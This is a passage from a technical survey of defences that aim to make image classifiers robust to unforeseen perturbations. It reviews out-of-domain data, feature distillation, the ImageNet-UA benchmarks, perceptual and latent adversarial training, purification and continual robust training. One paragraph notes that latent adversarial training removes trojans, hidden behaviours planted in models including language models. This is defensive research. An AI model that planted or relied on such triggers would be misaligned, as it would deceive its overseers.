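The proof by Deng and colleagues uses this argument, but the example in their theorem doesn't show the advantage. The example sets every entry of μ to 2ε in the target data and ε in the shifted data. The two averages point in the same direction, and this classifier depends only on direction, so with enough data the two sources work equally well.

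Deng and colleagues searched Bing for terms such as dog breeds and aircraft models, and within hours had about 500,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave the expected label for 68% of them. Adding these pictures to adversarial training brought accuracy under attack to 58.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 55.4% for TRADES without extra data. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a second experiment, they added noise to extra images of house numbers to make them less like the target data. The extra images still helped, but less as the noise increased.

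*Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (Saberi, Movasaghinia et al., 2023) extends the theory to classes that overlap heavily. Its method uses the unlabelled data to keep the decision boundary out of regions dense with data. With m labelled examples, it beats learning from labelled data alone once the number of unlabelled examples reaches the order of m²/d. The unlabelled data may deviate only slightly from the target data, and each class must form a cluster.

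### Unrelated images with uniform labels

Pseudo-labels make little sense for images that show none of the target classes. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, give all such images the same label, which assigns equal probability to every class. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + α E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, u + δ, uniform) ]

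The first term is ordinary adversarial training on target images x. The second, weighted by α, trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a source image u, even under attack.

The method relies on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. A robust feature, such as the outline of a truck, is closely linked to the class and survives small pixel changes. Non-robust features are faint patterns, each weakly linked to the class, that an attacker can easily reverse. Lee and colleagues assume that unrelated images contain the same faint patterns but not the robust features of the target classes. A classifier that relies on these patterns will favour some class on an unrelated image, and training with a uniform label, which gives every class equal probability, penalises that preference.

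They derive this for a linear classifier. Let η be the strength of the non-robust features in the source images and λ the amount by which the attack shifts a feature. If the robust feature has a positive weight, the source term reduces that weight at a rate of about λ/2 and each non-robust weight at about (η + λ)/2. With η = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the rates are 0.05 and 0.5, so the non-robust weights shrink ten times as fast. Training on the target images has to restore the weight that the robust feature loses.

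The table shows accuracy with and without the source images. PGD is the gradient search of Mądry and colleagues, CW is a similar search with a different loss, and AutoAttack combines four attacks.

| Target data and training | Unperturbed | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.5% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| The same with source images | 86.6% | 56.8% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
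| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.2% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| The same with source images | 86.8% | 59.7% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 82.8% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| The same with source images | 81.9% | 59.0% | 54.7% | 53.8% |

AutoAttack is the most reliable of the three tests because a defence has to withstand all four of its attacks. The gain under AutoAttack was less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points on the ImageNet classes, at most about half the gain under PGD. Raising α from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD by 2.0 points but lowered it under CW by 1.4. Lee and colleagues suggest that unrelated images contain fewer of the features that stronger attacks exploit.

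House numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products have no apparent connection to CIFAR-10, yet each raised accuracy by about 3 points under PGD and by 0.6 to 1.1 points under CW. The same effect might partly explain why untranslated house numbers helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, if consistency training on them also reduces the weight of shared faint patterns. Nobody seems to have tested this. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well a given source will work.

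In both papers, the designer knows the attack in advance. Training and testing use the same set of small pixel changes, which code can apply to any target image. The out-of-domain images add data but no information about new perturbations.

### Copying the structure of a teacher's features

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) gives the standard loss for an example x with label y:

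α L_hard( f_S(x), y ) + (1 − α) L_soft( f_S(x), f_T(x) )

The first term compares the student's output f_S(x) with the correct label, and the second compares it with the teacher's output f_T(x). If the teacher is robust, the student can acquire part of that robustness. But this loss requires the teacher and student to have the same classes, so a teacher trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 cannot provide outputs for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

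Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, avoid this problem by comparing internal features. For a batch of images, one can list how similar the teacher's features are for every pair of images, and do the same for the student. The two tables K_T and K_S have the same size even if the networks have different classes and numbers of features. Their agreement is the centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ⟨K_T, K_S⟩ / ( ‖K_T‖ · ‖K_S‖ )

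This is the cosine similarity between the tables, computed after subtracting the average features. It equals 1 when the tables are identical up to scale. (The formula printed in the paper squares the two norms, apparently by mistake, since identical tables would then generally not score 1.) The student, already trained on its own task, then minimises

α L_task + (1 − α)(1 − CKA)

The teacher and student both receive only clean images from the student's dataset, so this step needs neither corrupted images nor the teacher's training data. The idea is that a network trained on corrupted images groups clean images by features that survive corruption, and that a student with the same grouping will rely on similar features.

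### Corruptions the teacher never saw

The teachers trained on 15 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested the students on clean images and on four kinds of corruption that the teachers had not seen: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. The table gives the average accuracy over all these test images for three network designs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet |
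|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 52.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Fine-tuning the robust network | 53.0% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
| New last layer first, then fine-tuning | 50.5% | 19.6% | 24.0% |
| Matching feature values (Hints) | 52.9% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed features (LwF) | 54.9% | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| BIRD | 57.1% | 24.3% | 25.7% |

Fine-tuning, which continues training the robust network on the new dataset, mostly erased the benefit. Hints, a more conventional form of distillation, matches the feature values themselves. It gained at most 0.3 points, while BIRD gained 3.0 to 4.5, so the form of the comparison matters a great deal.

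The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 16% over the next best method. This figure seems to be a share of the gap between an ordinary student and one trained directly on corrupted images. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, BIRD closed 32.6% of this gap and LwF closed 16.2%. BIRD's largest accuracy lead over the next best method was 2.8 points. BIRD also lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 to 3 points.

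The students became more robust to corruptions that their teachers never saw, but these corruptions were not very new. Speckle noise resembles the three kinds of noise in the teachers' training, and the other three are the held-out corruptions that Wong and Kolter used, which were a fairly weak test. A stronger test would use the dissimilar corruptions of Mintun and colleagues.

### How good the teacher has to be

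The teacher can be much smaller than the student. Pogoncheff and Beyeler used MobileNetV2 to guide ten student architectures, including a ResNet-152 about 25 times its size, and every student improved. With a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-152 went from 56.6% to 59.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 24.4% to 28.6% on TinyImageNet. Teachers built on AlexNet often failed to help, especially when the student's dataset was complex. AlexNet usually has many more parameters than MobileNetV2 but was the weakest teacher on both clean and corrupted images, so a teacher's performance seems to matter more than its size.

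To find out what makes a good teacher, the researchers trained 144 teachers on different datasets and random subsets of the corruptions, and paired each with students on three datasets. Three measurements of a teacher's features explained 74% to 86% of the variation in the students' accuracy on corrupted images. The best single predictor was how well the features still indicated an image's class after it was corrupted.

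Computing this predictor requires corrupted images from the student's dataset, which a designer does not have when the perturbation is unforeseen. Pogoncheff and Beyeler also used the predictor to choose which layers to match, so their main experiment relied partly on such images. The exact choice of layers probably made little difference, since nearby layers worked almost as well.

Other work disagrees on whether the teacher must be robust at all. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) supports the idea behind BIRD. The paper's method uses only the teacher's features on clean images, yet its success depended on a teacher trained against attacks. However, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness to attacks.

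A student can also become robust with an ordinary teacher if the student's training includes the perturbation. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026), the teacher receives a clean image and the student a distorted copy, and the student learns to produce the teacher's features. This resembles consistency regularisation and requires a known distortion. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) instead trains students on blends of two images. These students became more robust to smooth changes but more vulnerable to Gaussian noise, which is very different from a blend. As with augmentation, the benefit depended on how closely the training data resembled the test data.

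*What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (2026) reports that a noise-sensitive teacher can work better than a noise-robust one. A student trained with the speech model HuBERT as its teacher scored 94.1% on a noisy speech task, higher than earlier work had reported with a noise-robust version of HuBERT. The paper attributes this to noise in the teacher's features, which strengthens the training signal that suppresses noise in the student.

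The student's robustness to added noise also carried over from speech to music and environmental sounds, but the same training made it worse at musical tasks that depend on pitch or timbre, because the augmentations had removed those cues. A change of pitch that preserves a spoken sentence's meaning can turn one melody into another, so what counts as a perturbation in the source data may not count as one in the target data.

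## Adversarial training tested on attacks it never saw

Extra images and robust teachers can help a network resist an attack it was trained against, but a real attacker may choose a different one. Defending against an unseen attack is an especially hard form of level 4, because the attacker searches for the most damaging version of each change. The experiments train a network against one attack and test it against others.

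The training attack usually changes pixels slightly, under one of two limits. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel value move by up to ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels strongly or many pixels slightly.

### Scoring robustness to unforeseen attacks

Accuracies under different attacks are hard to compare, since 30% may be excellent against a severe attack and poor against a mild one. Kang and colleagues therefore score a model relative to networks trained on the attack in question. For an attack A, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) is

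UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ ATA(A, ε_k)

Both sums run over six attack sizes ε_k. Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A at each size, and ATA (adversarial training accuracy) is the best accuracy achieved at that size by training on A. If the model's six accuracies add up to 150 and the six ATA values add up to 300, its UAR is 50.

The mUAR is the average UAR over the six attacks in the ImageNet-UA suite: fog, snow, elastic warping, striped "Gabor" noise, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, and ℓ1 changes, whose total size across all pixels is limited.

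Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using these six attacks and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks at different sizes. The table shows some of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results, with sizes on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training attack and size | Unperturbed images correct | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
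| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Raising the size of the ℓ∞ perturbations used in training from 8 to 32 improved the score on ℓ∞ attacks but cut the mUAR by about 10 points. Testing only on ℓ∞ attacks, which is the usual practice, would have missed this drop.

Training against ℓ2 changes worked better than training against ℓ∞ changes. At size 2,400, it gave higher ordinary accuracy than ℓ∞ training at size 16, and an mUAR 13 points higher. An undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0, so robustness to small pixel changes carries over to quite different attacks, though fog was an exception. An mUAR of about 50 is still far below the scores of the best networks for each single attack, which were above 80 and often above 90.

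Training against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the computation but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which uses no adversarial search, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Nineteen attacks in the 2023 version

A revised version of the paper, with Max Kaufmann as first author, appeared in October 2023. It contains nineteen attacks, eight of which form the benchmark. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under these eight attacks at medium strength, so its values cannot be compared with mUAR values. The researchers also ran a study with human viewers to check that images keep their meaning at this strength.

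The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Attack | Standard training | ℓ∞ training (ε = 8/255) | ℓ2 training (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic warping | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood-grain pattern | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
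| Pixelation | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| All eight (UA2) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Without JPEG | 1.8% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

Kang and colleagues again recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but here its entire lead comes from the JPEG attack. JPEG describes each small block of a picture as a sum of wave patterns. This conversion roughly preserves the ℓ2 size of a change, so ℓ2 training may already have covered similar changes. The two kinds of training do about equally well on the other seven attacks, and neither helps much against Gabor noise or coloured polygons, which cover parts of the picture with strong patterns.

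This time, stronger ℓ∞ training raised the overall score, with UA2 increasing from 7.9% at ε = 4/255 to 10.0% at 8/255. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because the mUAR had barely changed between these two values of ε and fell at larger ones.

Augmentation gave mixed results. DeepAugment with AugMix had cut errors on ImageNet-C by 17 points in tests by Mintun and colleagues, but it raised UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Models' scores on ImageNet-C, however, correlated with their scores on random versions of the new attacks. The difference therefore comes from the search for the most damaging setting, and robustness to random corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness to that search.

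PixMix worked better when combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, UA2 was 15.0% with PixMix alone, 37.3% with ℓ∞ training alone and 45.1% with both. Adding PixMix to ℓ∞ training also raised ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. PixMix's patterns may resemble some of the attacks, which would explain part of the gain.

Another method trains a second network to generate noise that protects against several pixel limits at once. The paper reports that this method scores 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single limit. But another table in the paper lists 45.8% for an ℓ2-trained network of the same design, so the gain may be much smaller.

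A network can also score fairly well on UA2 without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a convolutional network, scored 19.2% even though an ℓ∞ attack of size 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on a large image collection, had the highest score, 27.7%.

### Training within a perceptual distance

Pixel limits are a poor measure of how different two pictures look. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, but a viewer hardly notices. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), therefore allows every change that looks small. It estimates this from the hidden layers of an image classifier:

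d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Here φ(x) lists the classifier's rescaled hidden activations for image x. PAT is adversarial training in which the attacker may use any image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The allowed set includes slight warps, colour shifts and small pixel changes, so the designer doesn't need to specify each one.

Dai and colleagues (2022) compare PAT networks on CIFAR-10 under four attacks: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring. Their union accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Raising ε from 0.5 to 1 increased union accuracy from 2.1% to 27.8% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 86.6% to 71.6%.

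PAT did not make the network robust even to perturbations within its training bound. The strongest perceptual attack cut the ε = 1 network's accuracy to 9.8%, although it used only half the perceptual distance allowed in training. The search for adversarial images during training presumably misses many of the most damaging ones.

PAT's original test overlapped heavily with its training set, so ImageNet-UA is a more independent test. On 100 ImageNet classes, Kang and colleagues measured a UA2 of 26.2% for PAT, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on pixel limits. This 3.6-point advantage is much smaller than the CIFAR-10 figures might suggest.

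### Limiting how far features can move

Variation regularisation keeps the training attack as it is and adds a penalty on how much that attack can change the network's features. Dai and colleagues (2022) treat the network as a feature extractor h followed by a classifier g. For a set of allowed changes N, they define the variation as

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

This resembles the robustness loss, except that it measures features and takes the worst pair instead of an average. It needs no labels.

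Let S be the set of changes in training and T the larger set available to the attacker. If L_S and L_T are the expected losses under the worst change in each set, then

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ σ V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how fast g's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

To prove the bound, let x_T be the most damaging version of x in T. The unchanged image x belongs to S, so the worst loss over S is at least the loss on x. The gap between the worst losses over T and S is therefore at most the loss on x_T minus the loss on x. That difference is at most ρσ times the distance between h(x_T) and h(x). Both images belong to T, so this distance is at most the largest one that V measures.

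The designer can't compute V(h, T), because T is unknown. The method needs a further assumption, that small variation over S implies small variation over T. Formally, there must be an increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, such that

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every network under consideration. Dai and colleagues call it an expansion function. It doesn't exist if S contains only the original image, since V(h, S) is then zero for every network while V(h, T) can be large.

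An expansion function exists for linear features h(x) = Wx + b when S and T consist of pixel changes with ℓp limits (the family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), provided that W does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. Then a small response to the changes in S limits how strongly W can respond to any change. For a real network, Dai and colleagues measured V(h, S) and V(h, T) on 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 for each training attack. In all four cases, a straight line in V(h, S) with a fairly small slope bounded V(h, T). All four used ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, so they provide no evidence of an expansion function from pixel changes to fog or warping.

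The training objective adds the variation over S to ordinary adversarial training:

E[ max over x′ in S of ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ max over x′, x″ in S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ ]

The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives accuracy under the worst of these attacks: the training attack, larger pixel changes, warping and recolouring.

| Training | Unperturbed | Training attack | Training attack or warping | All attacks |
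|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty helped most against warping, an attack quite unlike the one used in training, so it did more than the evidence for the expansion function would suggest. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 3 points with ℓ2 training and 10 with ℓ∞ training. Even with the penalty, the network failed on seven out of eight images when the attacker could choose among all the attacks.

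The penalty was more useful with PAT. At ε = 0.5, it raised union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on unperturbed images only from 86.6% to 85.1%. This nearly matches the union accuracy of PAT alone at ε = 1, with far better accuracy on unperturbed images. Accuracy fell by about 7 points under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks but improved greatly under warping and recolouring. On ImageNet-UA, PAT with the penalty reached a UA2 of 29.5%, compared with 26.2% for PAT alone.

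Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack. The penalty also slows training because each step needs another search.

### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the features directly, without searching for an input that would move them. Let h be the lower layers of a network and g the upper layers. The objective is

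min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) ]

The perturbation δ changes the activations between the two parts. Any attack on the input, even one not yet invented, must act through these activations. If the attack changes them by less than ε, training has in principle covered it.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually improved both performance on clean data and robustness to held-out attacks compared with ordinary adversarial training. They also used it to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model and triggered by a particular input.

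The method suits language models because text consists of separate tokens, such as words or parts of words. An attacker cannot change a word by 1% in the most damaging direction, but activations vary continuously, so training can change them this way. However, a search over activations can find states that no possible input produces, and training against them may use up capacity the model needs to resist real attacks. Some changes may also remove the evidence for the correct answer. The designer still has to choose ε and the layer, and a new attack may move the activations further than ε allows.

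### Cleaning the input first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the attack from the image. The purifier is usually a generative model trained on clean pictures. One common method adds random noise to the image, which masks small adversarial changes, and then uses the model to remove the noise. The result should look like a clean picture of the same object. Training the purifier requires no attack, so the designer doesn't have to guess which attack will be used.

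*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that purifiers based on generative models handle unseen attacks better than adversarial training does, but that each depends on a model for a particular dataset and is hard to transfer to others.

Their own method needs no trained model. It shrinks the image by repeatedly averaging neighbouring pixels. If the adversarial changes to the pixels are roughly independent, their averages resemble bell-shaped noise, which existing compression methods remove well. The researchers checked this on 512 ImageNet pictures and found that the distribution of the changes came closer to a bell shape as the pictures shrank.

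The method then rebuilds the image one resolution at a time. A plain reconstruction would copy the attack back in as detail returned. To prevent this, the loss at resolution d is

‖x_d − (ŷ + δ*)‖ + ‖P(y_{d−1}) − ŷ‖

where x_d is the attacked image at that resolution, ŷ the new reconstruction, and P(y_{d−1}) the enlarged version of the previous one. The second term keeps ŷ close to the cleaner, coarser picture. The term δ* is a limited change, chosen by a search to make the reconstruction differ from the attacked image in structure, so that ŷ itself doesn't have to reproduce the attack.

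Lin and colleagues report that their purifier improves average robust accuracy by 26% over adversarial training across different pixel limits, and by 9% over other purifiers across several attacks. They argue that existing attacks work less well against a purifier with no fixed parameters. This is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker can adapt. Kang and colleagues therefore require every defence on their benchmark to let the attacker compute gradients, since earlier defences that hid them proved ineffective.

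Purification also relies on attacked images looking different from clean ones. Averaging would not remove changes that vary smoothly across the image. A generative model may not remove the fog that some attacks add, since foggy photographs are normal pictures.

### Architecture and pre-training

After choosing an ordinary pixel attack for training, a designer must still choose a network and a starting point. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pre-trained networks with between 5 and 90 million parameters. Each network went through further adversarial training on six small datasets, with two loss functions and three training schedules, for 1,440 runs in total. Training used ℓ∞ changes of size 4/255. The tests covered 23 types of perturbation: four attacks under each of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, and 11 common corruptions.

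The best combination was a ConvNeXt with 80–90 million parameters, pre-trained with labels on the larger 22,000-class version of ImageNet and then fully retrained with the TRADES loss. Its scores add up to 19.79 out of a possible 30, an average accuracy of 66% over the six datasets and five test categories. On two of the datasets, the best networks stayed above 80% in every category. Attention-based networks did not do better than convolutional ones.

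Starting from an already robust network helped most when the later training was short or changed only the last layer. With 50 full passes through the data, the best of these robust starting networks ranked ninth. A good ordinary network was therefore a better starting point than a robust one for a designer with enough computing power.

Models that did well on one category tended to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between categories was about 0.80, with 0.85 for large networks and 0.61 for small ones. This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a network before knowing the perturbation, but a high rank correlation doesn't mean any of the networks is highly robust.

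Only three of the five test categories test transfer to a different kind of change: the ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ2 attacks and the common corruptions. The other two are unperturbed images and ℓ∞ attacks with the same limit as in training, so the paper's description of all five as unseen in training is too generous.

### The same attack at another strength

Robustness can transfer poorly even when only the size of the attack changes. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ attack sizes and tested each network at every size. The last row shows their own method.

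| Training size (out of 255) | No attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Strength given as an input | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Hou and Liu conclude that robustness at one strength generalises poorly to others. Their figures show that this is mainly a problem when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. The network trained at size 1 lost more than half of the achievable accuracy at size 8. The network trained at size 8 did as well at size 4 as the one trained there, and about 6 points worse at size 1. Its largest loss was 11 points of accuracy on unperturbed images. Underestimating the attacker may therefore remove most of the protection, whereas overestimating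 the attacker moderately reduces accuracy even when there is no attack.

Their remedy is a single network that receives the attack strength as an extra input. A small module, which adds only 4.6% more parameters, uses this number to rescale the network's internal features. During training, the strength is chosen at random. On CIFAR-10, this network did at least as well as the separate networks at four of the five strengths. But on TinyImageNet, with a larger network, the method scored 21.8% at strength 8, compared with 39.6% for a network trained at that strength.

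The last row of the table unrealistically assumes that the defender knows the attack's strength. Hou and Liu also tested the network with its strength input fixed at 8. Average accuracy across the five strengths was 73.1%, compared with 74.7% when the network received the true strength and 69.8% for ordinary training at size 8. The network kept most of its gain over ordinary training, at least for strengths within the range used in training. They leave inferring the strength from the image for future work.

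Changing the type of limit causes a similar problem. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) report that training for robustness to ℓ∞ attacks typically reduces robustness to ℓ2 attacks. Their method trains a separate copy of the network for each goal, including accuracy on clean images. It regularly averages the copies' parameters and restarts each copy from the average. The resulting network performs more evenly across these goals, but the designer still has to choose them in advance.

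### Updating the defence as attacks appear

If no training set covers every attack, a designer can update the model whenever a new attack becomes known. Retraining from scratch each time is slow, so continual robust training starts with adversarial training on the known attacks and then briefly fine-tunes the network on each new one. However, the network may lose its robustness to earlier attacks during fine-tuning.

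Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, derive a penalty meant to prevent this. Here h(x) stands for the network's outputs just before they become probabilities. For two attacks with allowed sets C₁ and C₂, the difference between the expected losses satisfies, up to a sampling error,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average of ( max over x′ in C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ in C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ )

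where M limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one doesn't require one set to contain the other. The penalty is the term for the attack currently in training. Training can therefore reduce one half of the bound directly, but the half that belongs to an unknown attack shrinks only if the network's response to it happens to fall as well.

The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 changes, then fine-tuned it against warping, ℓ∞ changes and recolouring in turn, using only the newest attack at each stage. The table shows results for two of the attacks across these stages.

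| Newest attack | ℓ2, no penalty | ℓ2, with penalty | Warping, no penalty | Warping, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 62.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 69.2% | 11.2% | 47.3% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 25.8% |

The first row is the most relevant to unforeseen attacks because the network had not yet trained on any warped images. The penalty raised its accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 48.2%, nearly as high as fine-tuning on warped images achieved without the penalty. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 2 points but doubled the initial training time.

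In later rows, fine-tuning on ℓ∞ changes without the penalty destroyed most of the network's robustness to warping. With the penalty, the network still lost robustness, but more slowly. Replaying earlier attacks during fine-tuning worked better. With both the penalty and replay, accuracy under warping was still 58.5% at the end of the sequence.

The final network was correct under all four attacks on 34.9% of images, after 27 hours of training in total. Training from scratch on the worst of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% in 61 hours. Training from scratch also gave better results than fine-tuning on the two other datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile when a quick repair reduces the time an attacker has to exploit a weakness.

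In a wider test of initial training alone, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a single attack and measured accuracy under twelve attacks, including the eight from the revised ImageNet-UA. With ℓ2 training, a weaker version of the penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. About 60% of that gain came from warping and recolouring, and accuracy under the kaleidoscope and glitch attacks fell slightly.

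Penalising the response to random noise worked about as well on average and needed no extra adversarial search, but it harmed robustness when used during fine-tuning. The best network in this comparison combined ℓ∞ training with random noise and was correct under all twelve attacks on 8.4% of images, compared with 1.3% for ℓ∞ training alone.

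## Models trained on web-scale data and distortions new to them

In the experiments so far, the researchers largely knew what their networks had trained on. Nobody has looked through all the pictures used to train a model such as CLIP, which learns from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. If CLIP recognises a blurred dog, it may have learned to cope with damaged pictures in general, or its training data may have included thousands of blurred dogs. The 2021 retest of 52 networks could not distinguish between these explanations.

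In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to test models trained on web-scale data with distortions that are rare on the web. They first showed why ImageNet-C no longer works for this purpose. They searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million web images with captions, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. These corruptions are still new to a network trained only on ImageNet's clean photographs, but not to one trained on LAION.

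### Six unusual distortions

LAION-C applies six distortions to ImageNet photographs:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the picture with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and misaligns the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
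- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. At the highest, either people or a mid-sized network can only guess. As in the 2018 comparison with people, the photographs fall into 16 broad categories. Each category has 273 photographs, which gives about 131,000 distorted images.

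At the highest strength, geometric shapes hide 93% of the object on average and stickers hide 92%. Some of these pictures may show too little of the object to identify it, in which case the distortion is no longer strictly a perturbation.

### How new the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence that web-trained models have encountered these distortions less often than those in ImageNet-C. One is the search of LAION, which shows that the ImageNet-C distortions are common there, but they describe no matching search for mosaics or glitch art.

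The models' scores levelled off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, but were lower and varied widely on LAION-C. This also suggests that LAION-C's distortions are new to the models, but the evidence is weak, since a familiar distortion can still hide the object, and partly circular, because Li and colleagues chose the six distortions from a larger pool after finding that models did well on simpler ones.

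The last measurement is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), computed here with features from a CLIP model. It is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is the most direct of the three measurements, but it compares whole collections, and Mintun and colleagues found that a few close training examples can be enough to improve robustness. LAION could contain thousands of photo mosaics with almost no effect on the FID. It very probably contains some glitched pictures, since Li and colleagues based their glitch distortion on a public program for making such pictures.

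The evidence therefore supports the claim that these distortions are much rarer on the web than blur or noise, but it does not establish that the models had never seen anything like them.

### Models compared with people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory booth. Each person saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and had 2 seconds after each picture to click on one of the 16 categories, which made 11,400 trials in total. Participants with high scores received a small bonus.

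The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" column shows the highest score for each distortion among 18 models with published scores. Guessing would again score 6.25%.

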